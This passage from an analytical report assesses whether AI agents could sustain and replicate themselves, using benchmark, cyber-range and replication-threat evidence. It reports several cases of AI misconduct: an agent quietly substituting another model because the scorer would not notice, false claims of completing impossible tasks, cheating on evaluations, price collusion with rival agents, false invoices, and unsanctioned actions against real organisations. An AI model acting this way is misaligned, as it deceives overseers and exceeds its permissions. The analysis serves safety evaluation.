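Training can also improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on about 8,600 examples in which an agent makes a mistake, overlooks it for a while and then repairs it. The share of earlier mistakes the model recognised rose from 19.9 to 35.2 percent. It also solved 24.5 percent of the tasks it started from scratch, up from 9.2 percent. The same amount of training on ordinary successful runs raised that figure only to 13.8 percent. But the trained model still never finished the task when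 it took over one of the original model's failed runs 20 or more steps after the mistake.

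## Adapting to obstacles not met before

Even an agent that repaired all its mistakes would have to adapt when its usual method stopped working. During 2026 the leading models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores on a prominent test of learning unfamiliar rules, but they have done much worse when the obstacle was people.

### Three grades of novelty

An obstacle can be new to an agent in three ways:

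1. The task is unfamiliar but its rules are stable, as in a program the agent has never used. Whatever the agent learns about the rules stays true.
2. A route the agent knows has closed, as when a host stops accepting its currency. The agent has to find another one.
3. The obstacle involves people or systems that respond to the agent. A method that worked yesterday may fail today because the agent used it yesterday.

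A changed web page could belong to any of these grades. If the host has only moved its payment button, the page is unfamiliar but its rules are stable. If the host has removed the payment option, the agent can no longer pay that way. If the site has detected automated traffic and added a bot check, it is responding to the agent, and a new approach may trigger another check.

An agent whose account is suspended can move to another host if it has a good set of configuration files. But if the original host suspended the account because of something the agent did, it may watch for the same card or device when the agent applies again.

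A customer who stops answering is the hardest case to classify, because the agent doesn't know whether any route has closed. The customer may have lost interest, gone on holiday or never seen the message. A reminder could save the sale or lose it. The case belongs with obstacles involving people who react to the agent, since its next message affects the outcome, but much of the difficulty comes from having so little information.

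Whether an obstacle is new to a model also depends on its training data. Many people have written online about losing a hosting account, so a model that handles its first suspension well may be drawing on those accounts. To test adaptation separately from knowledge, researchers must invent obstacles that nobody has written about.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests agents on puzzle games that the foundation made itself. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed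 it the first time they saw it.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level, the foundation takes the number of actions that a typical successful person needed, divides it by the agent's number and squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that finished only the easy introductory level, in as many actions as the person, would score one-fifteenth, or 6.7 percent.

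In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, far less than an agent would score by playing every introductory level efficiently and no other levels.

Scores then rose quickly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, both of which ARC Prize tested in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September results for the same model in different scaffolds, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The latest pair of scores comes from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a newsletter review of Anthropic's newest large model.

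| Model | Date in 2026 | Minimal scaffold, the same for every company | Scaffold with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

At its highest reasoning setting and with OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. It observes that a model that has understood a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

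Some of the progress may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump by Opus 5, and considers targeted training a plausible cause. The foundation believes that models had similar practice for its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of the colours, which nobody had given it. The foundation made the private games in *ARC-AGI-3* different from the public ones to make such practice less useful. But a developer could still generate thousands of games with hidden rules, and a model trained on them might be better at games than at anything else.

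### The dispute over the two scores

The 37-point gap between Astra's scores comes from what the model can remember. OpenAI had complained about such memory limits in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The minimal scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model kept its past moves and short notes but lost the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

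OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48 percent on those games, because the scoring penalises every wasted move.

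The foundation originally argued, with good evidence, for a minimal scaffold so that a score would reflect the model's intelligence and not that of the engineers around it. In one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent with a scaffold that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0 with or without that scaffold. But OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about playing games, and ordinary ChatGPT users get both. The objection to hand-made strategies doesn't apply to a general improvement in memory.

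ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says they measure different things. Its minimal scaffold allows a fair comparison between companies and leaves the model to choose what to write down. The score with the other scaffold measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer made for it.

Astra's results at different reasoning settings support OpenAI's view that memory matters a great deal. With the provider's memory features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning off. In the minimal scaffold, it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning off but only 17.5 percent at the low setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its reply, which the minimal scaffold keeps. Memory can't fully explain Astra's scores, though, because Sol had the same kind of memory features and scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games.

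For a self-sustaining agent, the higher score is the better guide to day-to-day work, since the agent would use the best scaffold available. The lower score is more relevant after the agent switches model providers. It could take its notes along, but probably not the hidden reasoning that the old provider stored, so it would have to continue from the notes alone.

### Turning a game into a program

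Scaffolds that let a model write code have reached similar scores with older models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98 percent on the public games, the only ones the result covers. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second replayed it, and the better score counted. The researchers reported this result themselves. TNW reports that a scaffold from Nvidia let Opus 5 finish every level.

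Astra worked similarly when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program for navigation, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. This method turns an unfamiliar game into a programming problem, and programming is what current models do best. The method works because a game always reacts to a move in the same way, so the agent can test its program against the record of past moves.

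Learning this way can be expensive. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it covered each of the 55 games in the semi-private set once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. An agent might spend $342 learning to use a new host, because it could reuse what it had learned, but it couldn't afford to spend that much on every small job.

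### Unfamiliar programs and websites

The games have a narrow format, and evidence from ordinary software is less clear. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model couldn't have memorised that challenge, though it may have known a lot about the first Slay the Spire. OpenAI chose this example to show that its model was better than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested, and did not give a success rate.

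OSWorld 2.1 tests how well agents use a desktop computer. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 scored 89 percent with partial credit and 55 percent under strict scoring, so it often got most of the way through a task without completing it. The best earlier scores by a Claude model were 87 and 53 percent. Over roughly the same period, the record on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, rose by 16 points with the minimal scaffold. This suggests that getting better at these games doesn't make an agent much more dependable at office software. But the original OSWorld used common programs such as web browsers and word processors, which models know from training, and careless mistakes rather than novelty may be keeping the strict score down.

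Old research software poses a different kind of unfamiliar problem. In installation tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex failed on about half of the tasks, even though someone had once run all the software successfully and error messages showed where to look.

Websites can also change because of the agent. When a bot check kept Bottleneck Labs' agent Saul off a patients' forum, Saul adapted sensibly by writing to the founder, but this worked only because a person was willing to help.

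### When the usual route closes

METR has described an agent that found its own way around an obstacle. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), presenter Rob Wiblin recounts a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account that the testers supplied, but the account had run out of credits. In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 acknowledged that the task called for GPT-3.5 but noted that the scorer would check only the output. It searched the internet for a free model and used that instead.

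Whether such a substitution is good work depends partly on why the user specified the model. Someone who wants a paragraph translated may have named GPT-3.5 only because it was cheap. Another model would do just as well, and an agent that switched and said so would serve that user better than one that gave up. But someone studying GPT-3.5 needs that model's own output. Text from a different model would be worse than nothing because it would look like real data.

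Disclosure matters in both cases. A client who knows about the switch can reject the result, or object that a free service now has a copy of their files. Opus 4.6 switched because the scorer wouldn't notice, not because of what the user needed, so the substitution breached the instruction even if the free model gave a perfectly good answer. A conscientious employee would have reported the empty account.

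A self-sustaining agent has no owner to report to. If its model account ran out of credit, finding a free replacement would break nobody's instructions and might keep it running. So METR's example is evidence of a useful ability as well as of bad conduct, although it is only one case. In several other incidents in 2026, agents reached external systems that their testers had not meant them to touch.

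Some obstacles have no way around them, and the agent should then stop and say so. Wiblin cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 7 percent for the previous model. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80 percent of the time on a programming task that METR had made very hard. An automatic scorer that misses the cheating will record it as successful adaptation. ARC-AGI-3 leaves less room for cheating, because in the official runs the agent can act only through the game's controls.

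### When people respond

Fable 5.2 holds the record on ARC-AGI-3 in the minimal scaffold, but it did poorly on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a business. Andon Labs, as quoted by thezvi, reports that the model recognised the test and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts and paid 40 percent more for its goods.

Several commentators replied, fairly, that Fable 5.2 was right, since it was in a test. This makes the result hard to apply to real trade. Some caution would have helped Claudius, the agent that gave away a PlayStation 5 to journalists. But an agent that treats every complaint as a trick will handle honest customers badly, and it can't find out whether a customer is honest by trying the same move twice.

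Agents can adapt to opponents in some settings. In the vending contest in July, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded rival AI agents to agree to a minimum price, then undercut them by a cent. It could see the effect on sales almost immediately in the simulation. How quickly an agent finds out whether something worked may be another factor that separates the settings where agents adapt from those where they don't.

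### Does quick feedback explain the difference?

METR's report found agents "much weaker in domains that made hill-climbing difficult or risky". Hill-climbing means making many small attempts, getting a fast and clear result from each, and keeping whatever helps. Agents can do this when writing code, because a program runs or crashes within seconds, and on the practice networks where researchers test hacking skills. They usually can't do it when looking for customers. Wiblin mentions a trial in which Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs. Bottleneck Labs' agents had only $300 each, so a larger budget doesn't seem to solve the problem.

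The foundation made the related claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Astra's scores on games designed to require almost no prior knowledge cast some doubt on the knowledge condition, unless training on similar games supplied that knowledge. The scores fit the feedback condition only loosely. An ARC-AGI-3 game immediately shows the agent exactly what its last action did, but it doesn't show a score, and the agent learns that it was pursuing the right goal only when a level ends.

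In the 72-hour trial, GPT-5.6 Sol emailed 20 strangers and none replied. If each person had a 5 percent chance of replying, 20 emails would still bring no reply 36 percent of the time. At a 2 percent chance, that figure is 67 percent. The agent therefore couldn't tell a hopeless offer from a decent one that needed more time, and it had no good basis for deciding what to change. Sending thousands of emails would give it better information, but that would be spamming, and the email provider might cut it off.

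Blocked accounts and short trials could also explain the lack of customers. The trials had no human competitors, so they don't show whether the agents adapted poorly or the task was nearly impossible.

A direct test would vary only the feedback. Researchers could run the same simulated shop with sales figures that arrive daily, monthly or with random errors, and have both agents and people run each version. If the agents did not do worse relative to people as the figures became slower and less reliable, feedback would not be the explanation. A real-world trial could give agents and human beginners the same budget, product and channels for six months. The claim would be wrong if the agents found customers about as often as the beginners did.

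The claim could also fail if the models that master ARC-AGI-3 did badly on a new family of games with equally quick and exact feedback. Their present scores would then owe more to practice with games like those in ARC-AGI-3 than to a general ability to adapt when feedback is good. ARC Prize is already planning its next benchmarks and describes the current games as closed-ended, with fixed rules and goals.

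## Whether the whole chain lags behind its parts

Most tests of AI agents examine one ability at a time. A self-sustaining agent has to combine these abilities without a person doing any of the steps. A simple calculation suggests that agents will do far worse at the whole chain than at its parts. How much worse depends on whether the same runs tend to fail at several stages and whether the agent can try again. Researchers who have measured both the parts and the whole, mostly in computer security, found a gap that shrank a great deal within months.

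### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose the chain has five stages, one for each component, and that failing at any of them ends the run. (An agent really needs recovery and adaptation throughout, but treating them as stages keeps the arithmetic simple.) The agent can't complete the chain more often than it passes the weakest stage. If failures at different stages are independent, its end-to-end success is the product of all five:

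P(whole chain) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

An agent that passes each stage 60 percent of the time completes the chain about 8 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, it completes the chain 59 percent of the time.

If an agent fails each of five stages in 10 percent of runs, it completes the whole chain in 50 to 90 percent of runs, even if the failures aren't independent. At best, all the failures fall in the same runs, so the agent completes the chain as often as it passes a single stage. At worst, no two failures fall in the same run, so they add up and spoil half of all runs.

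| Success at each of five stages | Whole chain at worst | If failures are independent | Whole chain at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 8% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

For a mediocre agent, the 8 percent figure is one possibility in a very wide range. The calculation is precise only for agents that are excellent at every stage, and for them it predicts a small gap.

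Agents also do better at some stages than at others. An agent that passes each of four stages 95 percent of the time but earns enough money only 5 percent of the time has an average score of 77 percent, yet it completes the whole chain only 4 percent of the time. Perfecting the four good stages would raise that only to 5 percent. Because the agent's end-to-end success is close to its score on the weakest stage and far below its average, an average across components is a poor guide to whether an agent could sustain itself. This problem applies to RepliBench, where the best models averaged just over 60 percent but did much better at obtaining computing power than at keeping it.

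### Trying again

If an agent succeeds on 60 percent of its tries and gets three independent tries at each stage, it passes each stage 94 percent of the time and completes the chain 72 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when it gets one try per stage. Technical work often allows retries, because repeating a failed installation takes little besides time and tokens.

Some failures rule out another try. A host that has banned the agent may refuse a second application, and an agent with an empty account can't pay for another attempt. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of being final, allowing up to three tries raises the success rate per stage only to 74 percent, and the agent completes the whole chain 23 percent of the time.

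Repeated tries at the same task also tend to have similar results, as in METR's repeated runs. If every retry at a stage had the same result as the first try, retrying wouldn't help, and the chain's success rate would stay at 8 percent.

### Shared causes, shortcuts and copies

One circumstance can affect several stages. An owner who has died or lost interest might leave behind a working payment method, which would help the agent with money, servers and identity checks. Suppose an agent passes each stage 95 percent of the time in favourable circumstances and 25 percent in unfavourable ones, and that both are equally common. It still averages 60 percent at each stage but completes the chain about 39 percent of the time, almost always in favourable circumstances.

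Sometimes success at one stage causes failure at another. If strangers had paid the false invoices that Qwen 3.8 sent in Bottleneck Labs' trial, the agent would have had money but would probably have soon lost its payment account.

An agent can also skip a stage. The definition of autonomous replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* doesn't require an agent to steal its own weights, because someone else may already have leaked them. An agent that starts with a cryptocurrency wallet may never have to pass a bank's identity check. Removing one stage with a 60 percent success rate raises end-to-end success from 8 to 13 percent, and removing two raises it to 22 percent.

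Many copies of an agent can attempt the chain at once, and a single success leaves one agent running. If each of 30 independent copies has an 8 percent chance of completing the chain, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. Real copies aren't independent, because they share a model and its weaknesses, and a provider that learns to recognise one can block the others.

Failed copies also cost money. If each attempt costs $20, one successful copy costs about $257 on average at an 8 percent success rate and $34 at 59 percent. The $70 that Pip reportedly earned on iLands would cover three attempts.

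### Early tests that compared steps with whole tasks

In the 2023 pilot study by ARC Evals, agents managed many single steps but failed the complex tasks, as we would expect from multiplying the success rates of the steps. In a staged phishing test, an agent built on GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. When it delegated the research, it left out the target's university, so the research covered a different person with the same name. The agent then based its message on those results.

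A separate test of message writing would have supplied correct research and missed this problem. In a chain, each stage starts from the previous stage's output, including any errors, which is one reason the whole chain can lag even when every part scores well.

ARC Evals' agents often failed to create accounts with online services, so the researchers supplied account details for most tasks. They wanted varied measures of ability, and worried that closely related ones would all change abruptly when one ability improved. Similarly, if a single weak component holds back a self-sustaining agent, the agent's end-to-end success could stay near zero through years of progress elsewhere, then jump when that component improves.

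In 2024 Google DeepMind ran what it called self-proliferation tests on agents built from its Gemini 1.0 models. The researchers divided the tasks into milestones to record how far an agent got if it didn't finish, and estimated how much help it would have needed from a human expert. The agents reached many milestones but generally couldn't complete the tasks unaided. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

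The pattern also appeared in biology. In 2025, AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to produce a complete design. One error was joining the sequences in the wrong order.

### An attack in 32 steps

The most detailed recent comparison of parts and whole concerns attacks on computer networks. AISI tests single skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text, and whole attacks with simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the agent starts with no login details and must reach a protected database.

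AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert-level single challenges but finished the whole range in only 3 of 10 runs. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, finished none of its runs and completed an average of 16 steps.

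Multiplying the success rates of individual steps could explain Mythos Preview's result if the range contained about four independent obstacles as hard as an expert-level challenge and the model were certain to complete the other steps, since 0.73⁴ is about 28 percent. But AISI doesn't describe the range that way, so the match may be a coincidence.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. It solved all six of AISI's longest single challenges every time, including one that AISI estimates would take a person 12 hours, and finished the range in 6 of 10 runs. Multiplying the success rates measured on the single challenges would predict that it finished every run, so the four failures need another explanation. The range may include steps harder than the single challenges. Or the model may make mistakes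 specific to a long attack, such as forgetting what it has found or pursuing the wrong machine. Six challenges are also too few to rule out that the model's real success rate on long challenges is somewhat below 100 percent.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once, but only 7 of 11 long scenarios. The first score is more lenient than a single-run score because one success is enough to count a challenge as solved. On another of Irregular's test suites, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges. Whether the whole looks better or worse than the parts therefore depends on which parts the tester chooses.

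### How quickly the gap closed

These are the published results for The Last Ones, all with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Results published, 2026 | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
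| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models | July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The last two rows come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the best result rose from no finished runs to 6 in 10 between models released about three months apart.

Ten runs per model is a small sample. Seven successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 percent. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true rate of 45 percent, their results would still differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version never did, so the improvement is probably real.

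Because the success rates of the steps multiply, a long chain is hard for a mediocre agent, but a good agent can improve on it quickly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need to pass each one 96.3 percent of the time to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4 percent of the time to finish 6 in 10. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of finished runs, and someone looking only at single-step scores could easily miss that improvement.

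The steps probably aren't equally hard. If they were, and each run stopped at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which would happen only about 9 percent of the time at that rate. A few difficult steps may be stopping most of the runs. If so, a model that learned to pass them could go from almost never finishing to finishing often, without getting much better at anything else.

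The average number of steps is also a poor guide to whether a model can finish a run. Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6 but finished one of its ten runs. The other nine averaged about 15 steps.

### A wider gap for open-weight models

An agent that holds its own weights will probably use an open-weight model, and these models seem to lag further behind the frontier on whole attacks than on single skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind on single challenges, where it matched Opus 4.6. On cyber ranges, which test whole attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which put it about seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single challenges, but on one range, The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model for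 this kind of work.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from its data whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a plan for that long. Testers could separate these by starting fresh runs at step 12 and giving the model everything it should have learned by then. If it still failed, it would lack the skill, but if it passed, the problem would be the length of the original run, and better notes or more frequent restarts might help. The difference matters for a self-sustaining agent because a scaffold can supply notes and restarts much more easily than a missing skill.

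AISI treats the results from the ranges as weaker evidence than those from single challenges because it has so few ranges. Kimi K3 then finished The Last Ones once in July, about three months after AISI reported the first finish by any model. Open-weight models may therefore not be far behind in finishing a chain once, even if they take longer to finish it reliably.

### How much of the gap is a matter of budget?

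Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use, and a tight limit hurts long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish the range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI often limits single challenges to 2.5 million. Under that limit, it would have found that models did well on single challenges but could not finish the range.

Splitting the same tokens across several shorter runs doesn't solve this. One run of 100 million tokens sometimes finishes the range, but ten runs of 10 million would all have stopped too early, even though counting the best of ten attempts normally raises a test score.

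Money isn't a serious obstacle here. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a larger token budget helps only if the model can use it. In March 2026 AISI said that, until recently, extra tokens rarely changed a model's results. Many models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of the situation, recovered badly from failures and couldn't plan far ahead. Those are weaknesses in handling a chain, and newer models have at least partly overcome them.

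A larger budget would probably do less for an agent that sells things. Saul, the agent that tried to promote an iPhone app, used more than ten times the range's minimum budget in a day without selling anything. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming, and may help less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

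### Why an attack on a test network is easier to complete

The range is only a partial stand-in for the chain a self-sustaining agent would face. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also deliberately built a route through it, while an agent looking for income has no guarantee that one exists. Cheating can also inflate scores if testers don't notice it, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

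All 32 steps draw on related skills, so a model that improves at hacking tends to improve at many of them at once. The five components of a self-sustaining agent have less in common. A model that became twice as good at configuring servers would still have no legal identity and might have no customers. Progress on the range is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long technical operation, but much weaker evidence about whether it could sustain itself, because the hardest stages of doing so depend on other people.

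The range also ends when the agent reaches the database, but a self-sustaining agent that completes its chain has paid only one month's bills and has to earn the money again for the next. It can keep its accounts and server configuration, so later months need fewer stages, but it still has to find customers, which is what the agents in open-world trials did worst.

Cooling Tower illustrates how hard it can be to predict which part will stop an agent. AISI built it to simulate an attack on industrial control systems, which most hackers know little about. The first version of Mythos Preview never reached the control systems because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

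### METR's analysis and AISI's judgement

In 2024 METR published an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves and operate outside anyone's control. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to a large scale. A year later, AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions. These conclusions are compatible because METR considered how far agents that can already replicate could spread, while AISI assessed whether the models of the time could replicate.

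METR asked what would stop agents that could already earn money, legally or by fraud, and manage their own computing. AISI tested whether models released up to October 2025 had these abilities. An agent that fails AISI's test today could still join the population METR was worried about after a few more years of progress.

The chain argument also weakens the conclusions one can draw from METR's finding, because a series of obstacles can stop most attempts even if none of them is decisive. Five stages that each let through 60 percent of agents would together stop 92 percent of them if the failures were independent. Whether agents would multiply also depends on how many attempts each successful agent could pay for before somebody shut it down. At 8 percent success per attempt, an agent would need at least 13 attempts to leave more than one successor on average, compared with two at 59 percent.

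AISI's judgement is also partly out of date. It rested in part on models' weak results at copying and keeping access, which are technical tasks with quick feedback, and models have since improved greatly at such tasks. It also rested on the need to avoid detection. That reason has held up better, because the 2026 ranges still don't include defenders and so provide little evidence that an agent could go undetected.

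Tests have also turned out to be less separate from the open world than they seemed. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. This shows that agents can act outside a test without permission, but not that they could have paid for their own computing afterwards.

There is also serious disagreement about how far replication could go. More copies can do more work, but they also leave more traces that investigators could use to find them. Governments could put pressure on the companies that sell computing power, though there are many such companies and some ask small customers few questions. Rogue agents would probably also have far less computing power than the companies developing AI. So a few agents could plausibly be hard to get rid of without ever growing into the large population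 METR considered.
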